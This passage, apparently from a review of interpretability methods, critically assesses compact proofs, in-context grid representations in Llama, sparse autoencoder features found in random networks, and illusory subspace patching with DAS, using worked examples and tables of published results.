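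Wu and colleagues then applied the proof test to the explanations on 100 trained networks. In an ideal version of their circuit, the scores have the same pattern for every pair of inputs, so a proof can check one pair instead of all 14,400. The proof must also bound how far the real network departs from the ideal. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, and the matrix account did not yield a useful proof either, because it did not explain what the ReLU neurons do.

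The new proof also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. Many of these differed from the proposed circuit. Some had no neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others the neurons lacked the common direction that the circuit requires. The failed proofs thus identified networks that the researchers did not yet understand, even though all of these networks had the properties described in the two earlier papers.

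Interventions were less informative. Stander and colleagues altered parts of their networks and got results consistent with the coset account. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it.

The proof test has the opposite weakness, because a weak guarantee is poor evidence against an explanation, though a strong one is good evidence for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that their proof for cosets may have given a weaker guarantee than necessary. It is therefore fairer to call the coset account too incomplete to predict the network's accuracy than to call it wrong.

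Compact proofs are much harder to write for language models. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that researchers have so far had to write each proof by hand.

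## A grid that appears while a model reads a random walk

The periodic number codes of language models form during training. A geometric pattern can also form while a trained model reads a single prompt, with its weights fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on it, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B. The list never mentions a grid, but as it grew, PCA of the model's activations came to show one. (The lead author is Core Francisco Park. Kiho Park led the work on the vectors for animals and plants.)

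### The case for a map

The grid is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the activations from its recent occurrences, then ran PCA on the 16 averages. In late layers, neighbouring words were close together in the first two components. Rings and honeycombs of words gave similar results. In one experiment, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of a ring. Their representations were still close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching the ring.

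The model also learned to continue the walk. The researchers measured accuracy as the total probability it gave to neighbours of the current word. They compared this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph, which allows it to predict valid next words. The order of the two events is consistent with this conclusion but does not show that the first caused the second.

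Park and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies what followed the current word earlier in the list. They calculated how well an ideal copier would do if it needed to see a word only once. With 25 words drawn at random, the chance that a given word has appeared within 100 draws is 1 − (24/25)¹⁰⁰, or 98%. They rejected copying because the model's accuracy rose much more slowly, with a bend that this formula does not produce. But a real copier may need many examples before copying outweighs what the model learned in training. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, reused the task and treated such curves only as a sign of when copying becomes possible.

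### Copying pairs of words

Arditi (2026) argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model solves the task by copying. The proposed circuit, made up of previous-token heads followed by induction heads, continues A B C A B with C. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" at the next "apple". In a random walk, every such prediction is valid, because each word is a neighbour of the one before it. After several visits to "apple", the circuit has several neighbours of "apple" that it could predict.

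To test this, Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens. He then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model read walks of 1,400 words:

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads from outside both top-32 lists | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
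| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Guessing among the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.19. Without the top induction heads, accuracy still improved as the list grew, but without the top previous-token heads it levelled off.

The two ablations also affected the grid differently. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads destroyed it. The grid survived removal of the top 32 induction heads, but accuracy fell to 0.40, so a visible grid is not enough for good predictions. The intact model may still use the grid. If it does so through the induction heads, removing them would impair predictions and leave the grid in place.

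The ablations are strong evidence that these heads matter, but weaker evidence that they only copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identifies induction heads in large models by their copying behaviour, then argues that the same heads have a wider role in learning from context. Barez and colleagues also note that the circuit becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs.

### Why mixing with neighbours draws the graph

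Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads, which add some of the previous word's vector to the current word's. The previous word is always a neighbour, and over many visits to a word, each of its neighbours sometimes comes just before it. A word's average activation therefore contains its own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi gave 16 nodes random vectors of 4,096 numbers, then added the average of its neighbours' vectors to each node's vector. PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it.

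A ring of four words shows why. Number them 1 to 4 around the ring, so that word 1 has neighbours 2 and 4. Give them random vectors e₁ to e₄ of length 1. In thousands of dimensions these are nearly perpendicular, and we can treat them as exactly so. Mixing turns the first two into

f₁ = e₁ + ½(e₂ + e₄)

f₂ = e₂ + ½(e₁ + e₃)

and the other two follow the same pattern. The inner product of f₁ with itself is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. With f₂ it is ½ + ½ = 1, and with f₃, the vector on the opposite side, it is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The Gram matrix is therefore circulant, as it was for the sensors on a ring, with (1.5, 1, 0.5, 1) as its first row. (Longer random vectors multiply every entry by the same number.) The eigenvectors are:

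| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

PCA subtracts the average, which removes the constant pattern and its eigenvalue of 4. The two patterns with eigenvalue 1 then give the coordinates, with word 1 at (1, 0), word 2 at (0, 1), word 3 at (−1, 0) and word 4 at (0, −1). These points are the corners of a square, in the order of the ring. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, PCA may return a rotated version of this square.

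Before mixing, the Gram matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Subtracting the average leaves three equal eigenvalues, so PCA ranks the square no higher than the alternating pattern, in which each word has the opposite sign from its neighbours. Mixing breaks the tie by cancelling the alternating pattern.

The same calculation works on larger rings, including the ring of six sensors, whose readings were twice the output of neighbour mixing. A wave with k cycles on a ring of n words has an eigenvalue of (1 + cos(2πk/n))², so slower waves have larger eigenvalues and come first. On a ring of ten words, the first two components contain 22% of the variance before mixing and 60% after one round. The four-by-four grid is less regular, because corner words have two neighbours and inner words have four, but its leading patterns are also slow gradients across the graph.

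For their rings, Park and colleagues listed random pairs of neighbours instead of using a walk, so about half of the words follow an unrelated word from the previous pair. Mixing explains this case too, because the unrelated words contribute nearly the same average to every position on the ring, and PCA subtracts that average.

Mixing also lowers the Dirichlet energy. In the four-word example, the squared distance between neighbours falls from 2 to 1, while the distance between opposite words does not change. Park and colleagues proved that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing to too few dimensions, projecting them onto their principal components gives a drawing of the graph. But neighbour mixing would produce both the low energy and the drawing, so neither is evidence that the model searches for the graph's structure.

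Individual activations also suggest mixing. When Arditi plotted them, those for "math" after "plane" or "egg" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

### The late appearance of the grid

Arditi acknowledges that the toy model leaves out a lot. A real attention head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it, and a single head cannot pass on the whole vector because its output has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B also has many heads and MLPs that change the activations repeatedly, whereas the toy model has one mixing step. The experiments cover only the four-by-four grid, where copying pairs is enough to solve the task.

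The most serious gap is in explaining the timing. Previous-token heads work from the beginning of the list, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. If one round of mixing were the whole explanation, we would expect to see the grid sooner.

Arditi suggests that a theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) may fill this gap. Yang and Tanaka were also on Park's team. In the theory, attention averages over earlier occurrences of the current word and its neighbours, as well as over other words. As the context grows, each word's activations approach a single vector. Each further layer mixes these vectors again, strengthening the slow patterns relative to the fast ones. On the ring of ten words, a second round of mixing would raise the share of the first two components from 60% to 77%. The grid could therefore need both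 a long list and many layers.

The theory predicts the shape of the grid well, including how its outer words crowd together. It also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero, because the slow patterns survive. But Yang and colleagues assume these attention patterns instead of deriving them, and report that their four types account for over 70% of the attention connections in real models. One type, attention to neighbours found anywhere in the context, generalises what induction heads do. If the late grid depended on it, we might have expected the grid to degrade when Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads. The remaining heads may have been enough, but the timing still lacks a tested explanation.

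### Moving and removing the grid

In an appendix, Park and colleagues had changed the first two components of the current word's activation to match those of another word, which moves the activation to that word's place on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%. They called the test preliminary and claimed only that the components have "some" causal role.

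The result is compatible with copying, because a copying circuit must also identify the word it is looking up. A word's place on the grid helps distinguish it from the other 15. Moving "apple" to the place of "sand" could therefore make the induction heads retrieve the words that had followed "sand".

In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) tried removing the grid instead. He combined the leading components from ten walks over the same arrangement of words into three directions, then removed those directions from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads, which he calls copy heads, reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to guessing. Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant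 part of how these heads help.

This is the best evidence that the grid is not just a byproduct, but the control is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of the differences between the words, whereas the three grid directions were chosen because the words differ most along them. Removing the grid directions makes the words harder to tell apart, which would also hurt a copying circuit. A fairer control would remove other directions that distinguish the words equally well but do not show the grid.

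Another of Ransome's results supports neighbour mixing. When he kept the same words but changed their places, the plane that held the grid changed almost completely. In the four-word example, the axes of the square are e₁ − e₃ and e₂ − e₄, so the plane depends on which words are opposite each other. If the model had a fixed internal map and assigned words to places on it, we would expect the plane to change less.

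### Two competing graphs

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model infers the graph's structure as well as copying. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B lists that switched every 100 tokens between a grid and a ring of 16 words. They report that when both graphs used the same words in equal proportions, PCA showed both graphs at once in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend.

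The perpendicularity is weak evidence, because PCA always returns perpendicular components. The main plots draw the edges of the grid and then those of the ring over the same points, but the paper does not measure how well the subspaces align with the two graphs, leaving that to future work. Neighbour mixing would also add neighbours from both graphs to each word, so PCA might show traces of both, though the paper does not simulate this. Its measure of energy, which should fall as neighbours move closer together, went from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

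Kowalyshyn and colleagues also fitted curves to the model's accuracy and found that it needed more evidence for the grid than for the ring. They interpret this as a penalty on complexity, since the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16. But with only two graphs, the fitted penalty is just the difference between two starting points, and anything that makes the grid slower to learn would produce it. Copying might produce it, because a walk of a given length repeats each transition more often on the ring than on the grid.

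Their interventions are more direct. For activation patching, they paired each list from the grid with a list from the ring that ended with the same word. They replaced the final activation on the ring list with the one from the grid list and measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. It moved 60% of the way at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. The change also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring list.

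This shows that the late activation controls the prediction, which would be true under either account. The patch replaces the whole activation, and by layer 30 the induction heads could already have written their predictions into it. The neighbours that never appeared in the ring list could have appeared many times in the grid list, which the patch came from.

The steering experiment used one direction for all words. The researchers averaged the difference between final activations in grid and ring contexts, then added five times this vector to activations on new ring lists. The preference moved 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 2%, and a vector computed after shuffling the graph labels moved it by about −1%. These are good controls against a generic disturbance, and they show that the activations contain a usable difference between the two contexts,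 but not that this difference is a map. A walk on the grid visits inner words twice as often as corner words, while a walk on the ring visits all words equally, so part of the vector could favour common words. The vector also had much less effect on neighbours that had not appeared next to the list's final word. The claim of two mechanisms is plausible, but copying alone could still explain most of these results.

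*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by literal copying. Each place on a hidden four-by-four grid stood for four related words, such as four animals, and each visit produced one of the four at random. The researchers kept some pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the list. Gemma-2-27B still favoured these unseen pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than it favoured pairs it had seen. The model must have generalised, but not necessarily by using the grid. A looser form of copying would also work, such as repeating the pattern of a food word following an animal word. The researchers did not intervene on the activations.

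### Using the map for something else

If the model had a map, it might be able to use that map for other tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert in a context where it plays no causal role in the model's response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of words and confirmed that the activations came to reflect the layout.

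In one experiment, the models reliably continued a walk when it formed the start of their own reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the activations reflected the layout equally well. A copying circuit could have this weakness, since the last word of the walk is no longer the current token when the model has to answer.

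Another experiment added examples of a rule after the walk, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The open models reached at most about 40% accuracy on the two-step rule on the small grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so applying the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' activations reflected the layout less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in text before they answer, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

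Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. This is good evidence that the models cannot use the grid as a general-purpose map. It does not show whether they use it to continue the walk, because a representation that is inert in one task can still be active in another.

### Separating a byproduct from a mechanism

It is unclear whether the model uses the grid to make its predictions or the grid is only a byproduct. Arditi's ablation of the previous-token heads removes both the grid and the copying circuit, so it does not settle the question. Switching the heads off at one position would separate the two.

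The copying circuit needs previous-token heads at earlier positions, where they record which word came before. At the current position, the circuit uses only the current word, but mixing in neighbouring words there gives the current word's activation its place on the grid. An experimenter could therefore switch off the previous-token heads only at the current position. Accuracy should stay near 0.90 if the grid is a byproduct, and fall if the model predicts the next word from the current word's place on the grid. The experimenter would have to confirm that the activation had lost its place, since other heads may also mix in neighbours, and compare the result with removing the same number of other heads at that position.

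A further test could use a walk too short to cover every edge of the grid, so that some neighbouring words never appear next to each other in either order. If the model uses a map, it should give these unseen neighbours more probability than distant words that are equally frequent in the list. Literal copying gives no reason to expect this difference. The words should be unrelated in meaning, so that the model cannot copy a pattern between categories instead.

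## Sparse autoencoder features found in random networks

Researchers chose the words and layout for the grid in Llama in advance. Sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that Engels and colleagues used to find circles of days and months, let researchers look for a model's concepts without choosing them first. Many directions in an autoencoder's dictionary appear to stand for recognisable concepts, and researchers have often assumed that these are the features the model computes with. However, sparse autoencoders also find interpretable directions in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

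### Directions, strengths and labels

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x by

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is a strength that is zero or positive. A direction and its strength together make up a latent. An encoder computes the strengths from x, using a linear map and a nonlinear function that sets most of them to zero. A decoder stores the directions.

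Without a limit on the number of active latents, the sum would tell us nothing. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, any 2,304 independent directions and their opposites can reproduce every activation exactly. Training therefore minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the approximation error, and the second favours sums in which most strengths are zero. Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths at each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

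The claim that latents match a model's own features rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, that each feature is a direction, and that only a few are active at a time. If so, the sparsest sum of directions that accurately reconstructs an activation should consist of those features.

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers label them automatically. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses that description to predict where the latent is active in other text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the latent's interpretability score. In "detection" scoring, the model judges whether a whole passage activates the latent, and in "fuzzing", it judges whether the right tokens are highlighted. EleutherAI, a research group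 that developed such a pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### Autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

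| Version | Weights in the layers | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
| Randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random but fixed |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before training | Random but fixed |
| Noise control | Learned | New random vector at every occurrence |

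The researchers scored the interpretability of 100 latents from each autoencoder. The trained model and the three randomised versions had similar scores, all much higher than the noise control's. In the largest model, the trained version's scores even fell in the later layers. The autoencoders also reconstructed trained and randomised activations about equally well. The score was also insensitive to a clear drop in reconstruction quality on Pythia-1B, where a much smaller dictionary with only four active latents reconstructed the activations worse but had similar interpretability scores.

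Heap and colleagues found that one measure, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. This entropy is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

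Among the latents sampled from the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, the strongest examples for one all contained "trainers", and those for another all contained "papers". Some labels made the latents sound more abstract than they were. One label described adjectives of size, but the latent's top examples were all the word "small". Another described people or entities with authority over something, but the top examples all contained "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville.

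### Why sparse structure survives random weights

Suppose an input is a sparse sum of directions f₁, f₂ and so on. If we multiply it by any matrix W, we get

W(z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …) = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + …

Applying a linear map W to a sum of a few directions changes the directions but not their strengths, so the output is a sum of equally few directions whether W is learned or random. Random maps also roughly preserve angles, so directions that were easy to distinguish usually remain so.

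Text is already sparse when it enters a transformer, because only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens occupies each position. Even a random embedding table gives "trainers" the same vector every time, and the residual stream carries that vector into later layers. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a latent for "trainers" even if the transformer has learned nothing. The noise control breaks the link between a token and its vector, which would explain its low scores. The comparison is imperfect, though, because trained layers also cannot process noise as they process text.

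ReLU makes the equation inexact, so Heap and colleagues also tested small random networks. They generated inputs from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed them through an untrained two-layer network. Autoencoders could describe the inputs much more sparsely than Gaussian noise, but most of this difference disappeared in the network's outputs. This was partly because the outputs were fairly sparse even when the input was noise. Random layers may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

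### The same average from different latents

Other interpretability researchers blamed the scoring pipeline, not the features. Latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to label, and an average score weights them the same as latents for abstract concepts. Researchers at Anthropic had tried a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents but could make little sense of the rest.

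Heap and colleagues' data support this reply. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more kinds of token tended to have worse scores. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well. The paper's title changed accordingly, from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one that criticises only the metrics.

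The interpretability score is repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder five times and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The larger problem is that researchers cannot check the score on synthetic data with known features, because such data contain no text to label.

A stronger reason to distinguish trained from random networks comes from repeating the training of the autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. On a GPT-2 with random weights,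 the recurring group collapsed, although the latents could still have high interpretability scores. (The researchers call this their "dead-salmon" control, after a brain-scanning study described in the section on null models.)

The recurring latents also matter more to the trained model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing recurring latents harmed the predictions far more than removing four times as many non-recurring ones. The factor of four roughly compensated for the non-recurring latents being active less often.

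### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and generated activations in which 20 features were active on average. To match, the autoencoders had 3,200 latents, with 20 active on average. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

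When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence here because a large dictionary can approximate almost any vector. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the direction closest to the remainder, removes roughly 90%, even though the dictionary is unrelated to how the vector arose. An encoder chooses all the latents in one step, so it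 cannot search this carefully, but the example shows that we can learn little about the directions from a figure of 71%.

TopK, the fourth design, recovered the features much better, so the low figures do not reflect a limit shared by all sparse autoencoders on such data. TopK also did best on the *SynthSAEBench* benchmark (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), where features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. With 100 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the other three designs.

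### Dictionaries with frozen parts

No list of true features exists for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built three null models by restricting the autoencoder instead of the language model. The first has a frozen decoder, so its directions stay random. In the second, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it can move only slightly. The third has a frozen encoder, so each latent responds to a random direction and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder.

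The main tests used Gemma-2-2B and a dictionary of 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at each token. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, from the most useful one or five latents. "Editing" tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The results for BatchTopK were:

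| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The average interpretability score was 0.88 with the nearly frozen decoder and 0.90 with full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders.

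No single baseline matches full training on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest in single-latent probing but does poorly at editing, while the nearly frozen decoder comes closest in editing but does worse at probing. Across two models, three layers in total and two designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and full training perform equally well.

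The editing scale also makes the gap look smaller than it is. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder achieves only a quarter of the trained autoencoder's improvement. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so none of them edited much and we can learn little from the close match.

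The interpretability result has a more basic limitation. A latent's label depends on when it is active, which the encoder determines, but both versions with a restricted decoder still train the encoder freely. Freezing the encoder tests this claim better, and only about 30% of latents then scored above 0.7. It is still notable that some random latents are interpretable. Activations for related words cluster together, so the strongest responses to a random direction may come mostly from one cluster.

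The nearly frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its directions can still move toward real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random pairs in 2,304 dimensions have cosines of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a strong alignment with a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but partial alignment may be enough for probing and editing. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which still allows an alignment of 0.31, probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

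They chose this baseline because they suspected that ordinary training is "lazy", meaning that it improves reconstruction while barely moving the directions. After 5% of training, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still near their starting points. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found mixed results in transcoders, which are similar networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. Latents that corresponded to the MLP's neurons ended up almost perpendicular to their random starts, while the others had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starts.

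The recurring latents in GPT-2 are also evidence that laziness is not a complete explanation. If two independent runs started from unrelated directions and moved towards the same feature, but each kept a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, their final directions would have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. Gerasimov and colleagues required a cosine of 0.7 for a match, and about half of the latents met that threshold in nearly every run.

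Korznikov and colleagues also infer that TopK's success on synthetic data does not carry over to real models, because TopK with frozen parts scored close to fully trained TopK on Gemma as well. Their evidence does not support this. If the scores cannot detect whether an autoencoder has recovered true features, a close match between scores cannot show that TopK failed to recover them. They conclude more cautiously, calling the results a critique of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

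### What the baselines rule out

The baselines show that two common arguments for these features fail. Features can get a high average interpretability score even if the network did not learn them, and a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without containing the true features. The baselines also weaken the argument from probing, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept.

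The entropy and recurrence results support the narrower claim that autoencoders capture something specific to trained networks, and the baselines do not refute it. The baselines also do not show that any particular latent is meaningless. A high-scoring latent in a trained model may still be a real feature, but its score is not enough to establish that.

Some researchers argue that latents can be useful even if they describe the data and not the model's computation. This is reasonable for finding or classifying text, where only accuracy matters. There is little reason to use a latent for "trainers", though, since an ordinary text search would find the same passages. Latents that describe only the data also don't help anyone who wants to know how a model reaches an answer.

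A latent can closely match the direction of a true feature and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined two small autoencoders trained on data with known features and found causally inert latents whose cosines with the true directions were 0.986 or higher. Ablation, the usual test of whether a latent matters, also needs baselines. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted 328 causally relevant latents in a trained autoencoder and still counted 225 after replacing its decoder with random directions.

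Ablation effects are also hard to compare between dictionaries because researchers usually ablate a latent at the token where it is most active, and that token depends on the dictionary. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights and found that a given latent was most active at the same token in any two of them only 14% of the time. When he measured all six at the same tokens, much of the apparent difference in a latent's effect disappeared. A fair comparison between a trained dictionary and a frozen one would also need to measure both at the same tokens.

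## Interventions that succeed without finding the mechanism

Interventions have been the best evidence in most of the cases so far, but in the networks that learned group multiplication, one appeared to support an account that could not be true. Many interpretability researchers hold that an intervention settles whether a mechanism is real, because if changing one part of a network changes the output exactly as the mechanism predicts, the network must be using that part. This inference is riskier when researchers use an optimiser to search for the place to intervene, because the search may find a way to control the output that the network never uses.

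### Patching along one direction

Researchers who think that a feature lies along a single direction can patch only the part of the activation along it. Let b be the activation on the input being run, a the activation on another input, and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

b + (v · a − v · b)v

This replaces the component along v with its value from the other input and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. In the example of the neuron that responds to x₁ − x₂, patching in the difference part meant patching along (1, −1)/√2.

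To find v, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patch changes the output in the intended way. Such a patch can work only if a and b differ along v and movement along v affects the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions.

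Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 + 0 + x = x. Only unit 3 passes the input to the output. Unit 1 also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For any inputs x and x′, the patched activation is

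((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is x′. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from unit 1 and writes half of it into unit 2, where the weight of 2 restores its full size.

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone leaves the output unchanged. Patching both units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and also leaves the output at 1. This happens because patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers the output by 4, which cancels the rise of 4 from patching along (1, 1, 0).

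### Names and landmarks

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go shopping together, John is named a second time as he hands over some milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model had to supply that name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced a circuit for this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

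The researchers ran DAS on that MLP anyway. Its 3,072 hidden units write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space cannot affect the MLP's output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average after patching.

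| Part patched | Fall in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

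The MLP behaves like units 1 and 2 of the small network. Patching one direction has a clear effect, but most of it disappears when the part of the direction that cannot affect the output is removed. Patching the whole MLP fails. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting does not explain the effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect.

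The paper's example of a successful intervention is a patch in the residual stream. All information from earlier layers at the patched position passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch. The direction that DAS found there has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for a typical random direction. The heads in layers 7 and 8 also write to the DAS direction, so it carries the name signal from them to the later heads.

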